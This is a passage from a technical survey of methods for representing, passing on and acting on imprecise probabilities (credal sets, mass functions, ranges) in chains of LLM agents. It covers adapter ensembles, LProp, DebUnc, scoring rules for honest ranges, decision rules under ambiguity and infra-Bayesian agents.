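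On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the systems committed to a single answer on 31 to 48 percent of questions. When given the wrong passage, they did so on 4 to 8 percent. This would be useful in the middle of a chain, because an agent with bad input would usually return several candidates instead of one confident answer.

Some of these benefits come from having five adapters rather than from keeping them as a set. When each method could skip the fifth of questions it was least sure about, Gemma's accuracy with the credal method was within one percentage point of its accuracy with an average of the same adapters on all five tests. With the other models, the credal method gained about eight points in two tests. The set helped Gemma more in detecting wrong passages on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the best score from the averaged adapters. With Qwen,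 the averaged adapters were better at detecting wrong passages.

Five adapters need five times the computation of one model, whether a developer averages their outputs or reports them as a range. Adding an adapter can widen a range but never narrow it, so if A uses three adapters and B uses ten, their ranges aren't directly comparable. Because the adapters share an underlying model, they can all make the same mistake and produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

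### Belief functions over words

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) changes what the model itself predicts. An ordinary language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and this one also gives a degree of belief to sets of tokens. In the paper's example, an ordinary model completes "Joe likes to play" with "baseball" or "basketball", each with probability 0.5. This could mean that Joe likes both equally or that the model lacks the information to tell which one he likes. A mass function can distinguish these cases by putting 0.5 on each word in the first and the whole mass on the pair in the second.

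A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets, too many for a model to predict a belief for each. One approach is to group similar tokens into clusters and have the model predict beliefs only for these clusters and for single tokens. To choose the next token, the model divides each cluster's mass equally among its members.

They tested the method with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2 on CoQA and OpenBookQA. They report that its answers were closer to the correct ones than those of the standard models, and that the width of the credal set helped to detect invented answers. They did not compare it with other ways of measuring uncertainty.

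The training target gives a reason to doubt that the width measures the model's ignorance. The target is 1 for every set that contains the actual next token and 0 for every other set. With the researchers' loss function, the best prediction for a set is the probability that the next token belongs to it. The best belief in "baseball or basketball" is then the sum of the beliefs in the two words, which leaves no mass on the pair itself. A perfectly trained model would therefore output ordinary probabilities, so any width comes from imperfect training. The width may still be larger where the model has seen little data, but the training doesn't reward the model for expressing ignorance.

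The masses also apply to the next token, not to a whole answer. To tell B how likely a fault is, a developer would still have to turn the masses for many successive tokens into one mass function on "faulty" and "sound".

### A guarantee for credal sets

The earlier method in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) does provide a coverage guarantee. It applies conformal prediction to whole probability distributions, using the distance between the predicted and true distributions as the score. Suppose A predicts the fault rate of each batch, and calibration at a 90 percent target gives a threshold of 0.1. If A predicts 0.7 for a new batch, it reports the range 0.6 to 0.8. Such ranges contain the true rate at least 90 percent of the time if the batches are exchangeable.

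In this version, every prediction gets the same margin, so the width doesn't show which batches A knows less about. The researchers also describe a version in which the model predicts how uncertain each distribution is, and the size of the credal set varies from case to case.

The main obstacle is that calibration requires the true distribution for each past case. A part is either faulty or sound, so its record contains no probability to compare with the prediction. The researchers tested the method on ChaosNLI, where several people judge how one sentence relates to another. The share of people choosing each label serves as its probability, but these shares are rough estimates if few people answer.

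Later methods have mostly avoided needing such data by taking bounds from several trained networks. Manchingal and colleagues do this with adapters. They measured how often their ranges were right but do not guarantee that rate, and they leave conformal calibration to future work.

### Passing on the alternatives

If agent A sends "crack, 0.6" and agent B later sees a test that rules out a crack, B can't tell from the score which other defects A considered. Describing those defects in full would add tokens at every hand-off.

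*LProp* passes on a compact record instead. For each candidate answer, the record contains the answer's name, its probability and 64 numbers that summarise the sending model's hidden state for that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network calculates a correction ρ for each candidate and updates its probability:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(ρ).

The factor exp(ρ) plays the same role as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but the network learns it from examples. For questions with more than two possible answers, LProp can first mix the inherited probabilities with probabilities based only on the new evidence.

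On one statistics question, the sender gave the wrong option, D, a probability of 0.92 and the right one, B, 0.05. B's probability rose to 0.77 after the receiver saw a new derivation, and to 0.87 after a check of that derivation. The researchers picked this case afterwards to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

In the main experiment, the sender had private evidence, such as the first third of a passage. The receiver got the record and then further evidence in stages, but never the private evidence. With Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question sets, LProp gave better final answers than four other methods in all eight settings and was better at detecting wrong ones. On average, it used 61 percent fewer tokens than AUQ, which keeps written explanations and reflects on them, and 71 percent fewer than UProp, which samples many runs. These counts exclude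 training, which was done separately for each setting on 512 to 4,096 questions.

In a smaller comparison, the researchers isolated what the message should contain by training receivers for different messages and testing them with Qwen3-8B on the same questions.

| Question set | Sender's answer (% right) | Probabilities only (% right) | Short text summary (% right) | Full LProp record (% right) |
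|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.9 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.2 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HotpotQA | 47.9 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 |

The "probabilities only" message listed the candidates with a probability for each, but it helped little outside BoolQ. The text summary, which described the private evidence in 128 tokens, came within two percentage points of the full record every time. A developer who can't access hidden states could get most of the benefit by sending the candidates with a short summary of the evidence.

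LProp also can't add a candidate after the hand-off. On HotpotQA, it can move probability to "other" but can't then identify the other answer. The sender and receiver must be the same model, because another model's hidden states would have a different meaning. And each candidate has one exact probability, so the record still can't use a range to distinguish the two coins.

### Debates with confidence

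*DebUnc* (2024) gives each agent in a debate a measure of how confident the others are. A developer can write this confidence into the prompt or use it to adjust the receiving model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. Adjusting attention worked better, which fits Hsu and colleagues' finding that bare confidence numbers had little effect on receiving models.

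The method needs open-weight models, and its results depend on the order of the messages. If agent 2's answer comes before agent 3's in the prompt, it affects how the model processes agent 3's answer. Agent 2 can therefore still influence the result through agent 3's message, even if agent 2 gets a low weight.

Each agent in *DebUnc* shares a single confidence value. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Agent Debate via Logical Credal Networks* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Trinity College, uses ranges instead. Three models debate a question, and each then scores every proposed answer by the probability it assigns to the wording. The lowest and highest scores for each answer form a range. The system also extracts the claims behind each answer and records which ones support or contradict it, again with ranges of probability. It then estimates the lowest and highest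 probability of each answer that all these constraints allow.

In a toy example about counting apples, the right answer gets a range of 0.20 to 0.67 and the wrong one a range of 0.18 to 0.55, so the system flags the question for a person to review. In the experiments, the system had to choose an answer, and it picked the one with the best balance between a high midpoint and a narrow range. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy after debate was 87.3 percent on school mathematics and 61.4 percent on a broader exam, compared with 84.9 percent and 59.0 percent for the best alternative.

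Lee and colleagues found that if all the agents accept a false premise early on, the range stays narrow and the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The ranges come from disagreement between the models, so they can't reflect uncertainty that is absent from all the models. The scores also measure how likely a model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. The higher accuracy shows that the ranges help in choosing between answers, but not that they contain the true probabilities.

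### How far the tests reach

Most of these methods have been tested at one agent only, as the table shows.

| Work | What it produces or sends | How far the test went |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A stated range for each answer | One agent, or several agents answering separately |
| Manchingal and colleagues | A range for each answer, or a list of answers | One agent |
| Mubashar and colleagues | A mass function over tokens | One agent |
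| Javanmardi and colleagues | A credal set with guaranteed coverage | One classifier |
| *LProp* | Candidates with exact probabilities and hidden states | One hand-off, through to the final answer |
| *DebUnc* | One confidence value per agent | A debate, through to the final answer |
| Lee and colleagues | Ranges calculated from a debate | Through to the final answer, but the system reads the ranges, not the agents |

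None of these studies had one language model send a range or a mass function to another that then had to use it to answer a new question. A developer could have ordinary software do the calculation instead of relying on the second model's arithmetic. That model would then only have to supply its own ranges, such as those for the delay rates of faulty and sound parts. Nobody has checked the coverage of a chain built this way either.

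### Rewarding an honest range

A developer also needs a way to reward accurate ranges before relying on them. If a score rewards narrow ranges, A can gain by understating its uncertainty. If it rewards only coverage, A can score well by always reporting 0 to 1.

For single probabilities, proper scoring rules solve this problem. Suppose A reports a fault probability of q and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the part is faulty and q² if it is sound. If A believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is

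p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. With a belief of 0.7, A expects to pay 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

Suppose A believes only that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and judges each report by its worst expected penalty. Its best single-number report is then 0.6, with a worst expected penalty of 0.24. The developer could add a separate score for the report "0.6 to 0.8", but A would choose that report only if its expected penalty were below 0.24 even when the true probability is 0.6. An agent certain that the probability is exactly 0.6 would then also do better by claiming the range, so the score can't make honesty the best choice for both agents.

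*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that such impossibility results hold when the forecaster and the user of the forecast don't communicate. In the paper's solution, the user announces in advance the probabilities with which it will choose among several rules for turning a range into a decision. The user doesn't name one exact rule because the forecaster could then tailor its report to that rule. For example, if A knows that B will use only the lower end of the range, A has no reason to report the upper end honestly.

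In a simple version, B tosses a coin to decide whether to use the lower or upper end of the range A reports, and A receives a quadratic penalty based on the number B uses. A calculates its expected penalty with its own lower probability, 0.6, if B uses the lower end, and with its own upper probability, 0.8, if B uses the upper end. A's best report is therefore 0.6 to 0.8. Reporting only 0.7, or widening the range to 0.5 to 0.9, would add 0.01 to the expected penalty whichever end B uses.

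This works only if A uses B's rule to judge its own payoff. If A considered the worst case over both tosses together, it would again report 0.6 for both ends. Singh and colleagues prove their result for idealised forecasters, and none of the language-model systems above is trained with such a score. The loss function used by Mubashar and colleagues has the problem it is meant to solve, because it gives its best value to a report whose two ends are equal. To train A with a randomised score, a developer would first have to decide how B might act on a range.

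## How can the last agent act on a set?

The last agent in the shipment chain has to act on B's conclusion that the delivery will be late with probability 0.46 to 0.78. Suppose a late delivery costs 100, and the agent can remove the risk by paying to reroute the shipment. If the probability of lateness is p, waiting costs 100p on average, or between 46 and 78.

This range is enough to decide whether to reroute at some prices. Rerouting for 40 is cheaper than waiting under every probability in the range, and rerouting for 80 is more expensive under every one. The range isn't enough at a price of 50, because rerouting is then cheaper only if p is above 0.5, and the range includes values above and below 0.5.

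### Rules for choosing with a credal set

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules. Stated in terms of costs, they are:

- **Interval dominance**, which Manchingal and colleagues applied to answers, rejects an option if its lowest expected cost is higher than another option's highest.
- **Maximality** rejects an option if some other option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set.
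- **E-admissibility** keeps an option only if it has the lowest expected cost of all under at least one distribution.
- **Γ-maximin**, or worst-case choice, picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest.

If the only options are to wait or to reroute for 50, the first three rules keep both. Under worst-case choice, the agent reroutes, because waiting could cost 78. Two more options show how the rules differ. The agent could send half the pumps by the other route for 26, which halves the cost of lateness. It could also wait and pay 5 to warn the customer, which cuts the cost of lateness from 100 to 94.

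| Option | Expected cost if p = 0.46 | Expected cost if p = 0.78 | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 46 | 78 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| Reroute everything | 50 | 50 | All four |
| Reroute half | 49 | 65 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| Wait and warn | 48.2 | 78.3 | Interval dominance |

A warning costs 5 whether or not the delivery is late and saves 6 if it is, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.83. Maximality therefore rejects it, while interval dominance keeps it because its range of costs overlaps with the others. Maximality keeps rerouting half because it beats waiting at p = 0.78 and full rerouting at p = 0.46, but no probability makes it the best option. Troffaes's argument for E-admissibility applies here, because tossing a coin between waiting and full rerouting has an expected cost of 25 + 50p, which is always 1 less than rerouting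 half.

Worst-case choice can pick an option that E-admissibility rejects. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.28 to 0.70, and an agent chooses among six bets. An agent using worst-case choice takes the bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. E-admissibility rejects that bet because, at every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. Choosing between two of the other bets at random, with probabilities of 20 and 80 percent, would pay 2.40 on average however the coin lands.

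Under the first three rules, a narrower credal set never leaves more options open. Worst-case choice usually selects one action even when the agent is completely ignorant, so an observer can't tell from the action how much the agent knew. Interval dominance is the quickest to calculate, and an agent can use it to discard some options before applying maximality or E-admissibility.

### Converting to one probability

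A Bayesian who uses 0.62, the middle of the range, reroutes at any price below 62, while a worst-case agent reroutes at any price below 78. At a price of 70, only the worst-case agent reroutes. Compared with not rerouting, this costs an average of 8 more per shipment if the true frequency of lateness is 0.62, and saves an average of 8 if it is 0.78.

Smets proposed that agents should reason with mass functions and convert them to a single probability only when they have to act. His pignistic conversion (from the Latin for a bet) divides the mass on each set equally among its members:

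p(x) = the sum of m(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain x,

where |S| is the number of answers in S. The masses that match B's range are 0.46 on "late", 0.22 on "on time" and 0.32 on "either". Half of the 0.32 goes to "late", which gives 0.46 + 0.16 = 0.62.

Smets wanted a single probability at this stage because it protects an agent from accepting a series of bets that guarantees a loss. He derived the formula by requiring linearity, meaning that converting a mixture of two mass functions must give the same mixture of the two converted probabilities. Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept this requirement.

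However, the result depends on how the developer lists the answers. If the list divides "on time" into "early" and "on the day", a third of the uncommitted mass goes to lateness, and the probability of lateness falls to 0.57. If it divides "late" into "one day late" and "later still", two thirds go to lateness, and the probability rises to 0.67. If rerouting costs 60, the agent would wait in the first case and reroute in the second, even though the evidence is the same. Denœux calls the choice of list a critical design issue that is often overlooked. He reports a proof that, over all possible subdivisions, the expected value can range from the lower bound to the upper one, so the developer's choice of list also determines how cautious the agent will be.

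Agents could also convert their ranges to single numbers at every hand-off. A would send 0.7, B would use 0.8 and 0.2 as its delay rates, and the result would again be 0.62. The two methods agree here only because B's ranges are equally wide for faulty and sound parts. But the last agent would receive no range, so it couldn't use any of the four rules or see that the choice at 50 was open.

Converting only some of the reports can be worse. If A sends 0.7 and B keeps its ranges, B's result is 0.52 to 0.72. Rerouting for 50 then looks better at every probability in that range, although A's full report allows a lateness rate of 0.46. The narrower range looks like a proper credal set but leaves out A's uncertainty.

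Early conversion also changes the result of merging. When two independent inspectors both send A's mass function, combining the reports with Dempster's rule and then converting gives a fault probability of 0.82. Converting each report to 0.7 first and then multiplying the odds gives 0.84, because the conversion turns uncommitted mass into evidence for a fault.

### When is a range too wide?

A range is too wide for this decision when it leaves open a choice that matters, which can happen only if it contains the threshold, the price of rerouting divided by the cost of lateness. The range from 0.46 to 0.78 is narrow enough when rerouting costs 40 or 80, because the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 fall outside it. It leaves the choice open at prices of 50 and 70, because the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 fall inside it.

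Even when the set leaves the choice open, the choice may not matter much. If rerouting costs 50, an agent that reroutes can lose at most 4 compared with an agent that knows the exact probability, because waiting costs at least 46. If rerouting costs 70, an agent can lose up to 24 by rerouting but only 8 by waiting. An agent using the minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum loss of this kind, so it waits at 70, while an agent using worst-case choice reroutes. Denœux objects that adding another option can reverse the minimax regret rule's ranking of the existing ones.

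Suppose rerouting costs 70 and the agent can ask A to examine the part again, which would replace A's range with an exact probability. If A answers 0.6, the range for lateness becomes 0.46 to 0.66, and waiting saves between 4 and 24. If A answers 0.8, the range becomes 0.58 to 0.78, and a worst-case agent still reroutes. If the two answers are equally likely, asking saves at least 2 on average, before any fee. But an agent that also judges the request by its worst case would pay nothing for it, because A might answer 0.8 and the agent would then pay 70 plus the fee. To work out how much to pay for the request, the agent needs some estimate of what A will answer.

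At 50, a worst-case agent would gain nothing by asking A. Even if A answered 0.6, waiting could cost 66, so the agent would reroute anyway. A narrower report is useful only if it comes from new evidence.

Handing the case to a person can be worth more than narrowing the range, if the person can find out what will happen. Suppose someone can phone the carrier, at a cost of 10, and learn for certain whether the shipment will be late. The company then pays 50 for rerouting only if it will be. The expected cost is 10 + 50p, which lies between 33 and 49, so calling first is better than rerouting at once for every probability in the range. Knowing the exact probability would have saved at most 4.

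Abstaining makes sense if someone can still act later at little extra cost. Otherwise, abstaining is also a decision. Here, an agent that declines to choose is in effect choosing to wait, which has an expected cost of up to 78.

### Plans that an agent later rejects

Choosing by the worst case can make an agent inconsistent over time. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a simple example. An agent has to predict whether a statement is true and loses 1 if the prediction is wrong. It knows the statement is true with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it will see a signal that could be related to the truth in any way.

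Before seeing the signal, the plan with the lowest worst-case expected loss is to predict "true" whatever it turns out to be, for an expected loss of 1/3. But whichever signal the agent sees, the generalized Bayes rule dilates the probability of truth to the range from 0 to 1. The best worst-case choice is then to toss a coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. This is predictable in advance, so the agent would accept up to 1/6 in additional loss to avoid seeing the signal.

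Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining an opponent who picks a distribution from the set. If the opponent picks before the signal appears, the original plan is right throughout. If the opponent picks after seeing the signal, tossing a coin is right throughout. The agent seems inconsistent because it plans against the first opponent and then acts against the second. Few agents face a real opponent, but the distinction still helps. When the unknown is a fixed fact, such as the crack rate in a warehouse, it cannot change after the message arrives, which favours keeping to the plan.

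Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, identified the sets that avoid the problem. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the signals with the updated beliefs of any member, possibly a different one, after each signal. They proved that, under their other axioms, worst-case preferences are consistent over time exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates every distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

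The set in the shipment example is already rectangular for an agent that will learn the part's condition first, since any fault rate in A's range can go with any of B's delay rates. A set that isn't rectangular has to be enlarged to one that is. There is always a smallest such set, but in Grünwald and Halpern's case it contains every possible distribution. The agent becomes consistent by giving up its knowledge that the probability is 2/3, and it would toss a coin from the start.

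Enlarging a set also undoes the benefit of labelled unknowns. When A and B labelled the plant as their shared unknown, the range for lateness was 0.58 to 0.66. Enlarging the set to the smallest rectangular one again allows a part from the old plant in a shipment from the new one, so the range returns to 0.46 to 0.78. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that a set can be rectangular for one order of receiving information and not for another. A developer would therefore have to know in advance what the agent will learn and when.

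Another reply is to commit to the original plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) treats this as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves. Resolute choice prevents an agent from paying to avoid information or choosing a plan that is worse than another in every case. However, the agent can no longer plan by working backwards and choosing the best action at each later stage, because the value of a later action depends on the rest of the plan. Jaffray proposes versions that are still practical to compute. In a chain, the planner and the agent that acts may be different programs, so the plan has to be sent with the report, and the last agent has to follow it even when another action looks better given its own set.

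### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator called Diffractor introduced in 2020, changes the update rule instead. When a signal rules out some possibilities, the agent records what its plan would have earned in them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in economics in 1993.

In Grünwald and Halpern's case, suppose a correct prediction earns 1 and the agent's plan is to predict "true" after either signal. Once it sees signal s, it scores each possible action as

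P(s, and the action is correct) + P(the other signal, and "true" is correct).

These add up to 2/3 under every distribution in the set if the agent predicts "true", but the total can be as low as 1/3 if it tosses a coin. The agent therefore keeps to its plan without enlarging its set. The message must be longer, though, because another agent that takes over after the signal needs the second term as well as the updated probabilities.

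Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version of an infra-Bayesian agent. Their agents used reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, and repeatedly chose between two options, called arms. They first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when its set contains a single distribution.

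In the next test, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It had a better worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain the probabilities lay at one corner of the allowed region. The comparison is weak because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

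In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward was a trap because it also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 that it was. They either always chose the arm with the higher expected reward (greedy) or used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent got than one that knew the true world.

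| Worlds that were risky (%) | Agent | Bayesian's initial probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe (%) | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65.0 | 609.6 |
| 99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5 | 28.8 |
| 99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5 | 595.2 |
| 1 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
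| 1 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. It did far better than Bayesians whose prior was badly wrong, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, which is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. An agent would lose that much by choosing the worse arm 99 times, so the typical infra-Bayesian agent seems to have avoided the better arm almost throughout. Whether that much regret is acceptable depends on how much a developer trusts the prior and how bad a catastrophe would be.

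The team also tried Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

All the comparison agents were Bayesian. A worst-case agent that updates every distribution in the ordinary way might have done just as well in the trap test, so the results support worst-case choice more than the new update rule. The tasks had a few possible outcomes and no states that change with the agent's actions. Aryal and colleagues list problems with several dependent steps, where consistency over time would matter most, as future work.
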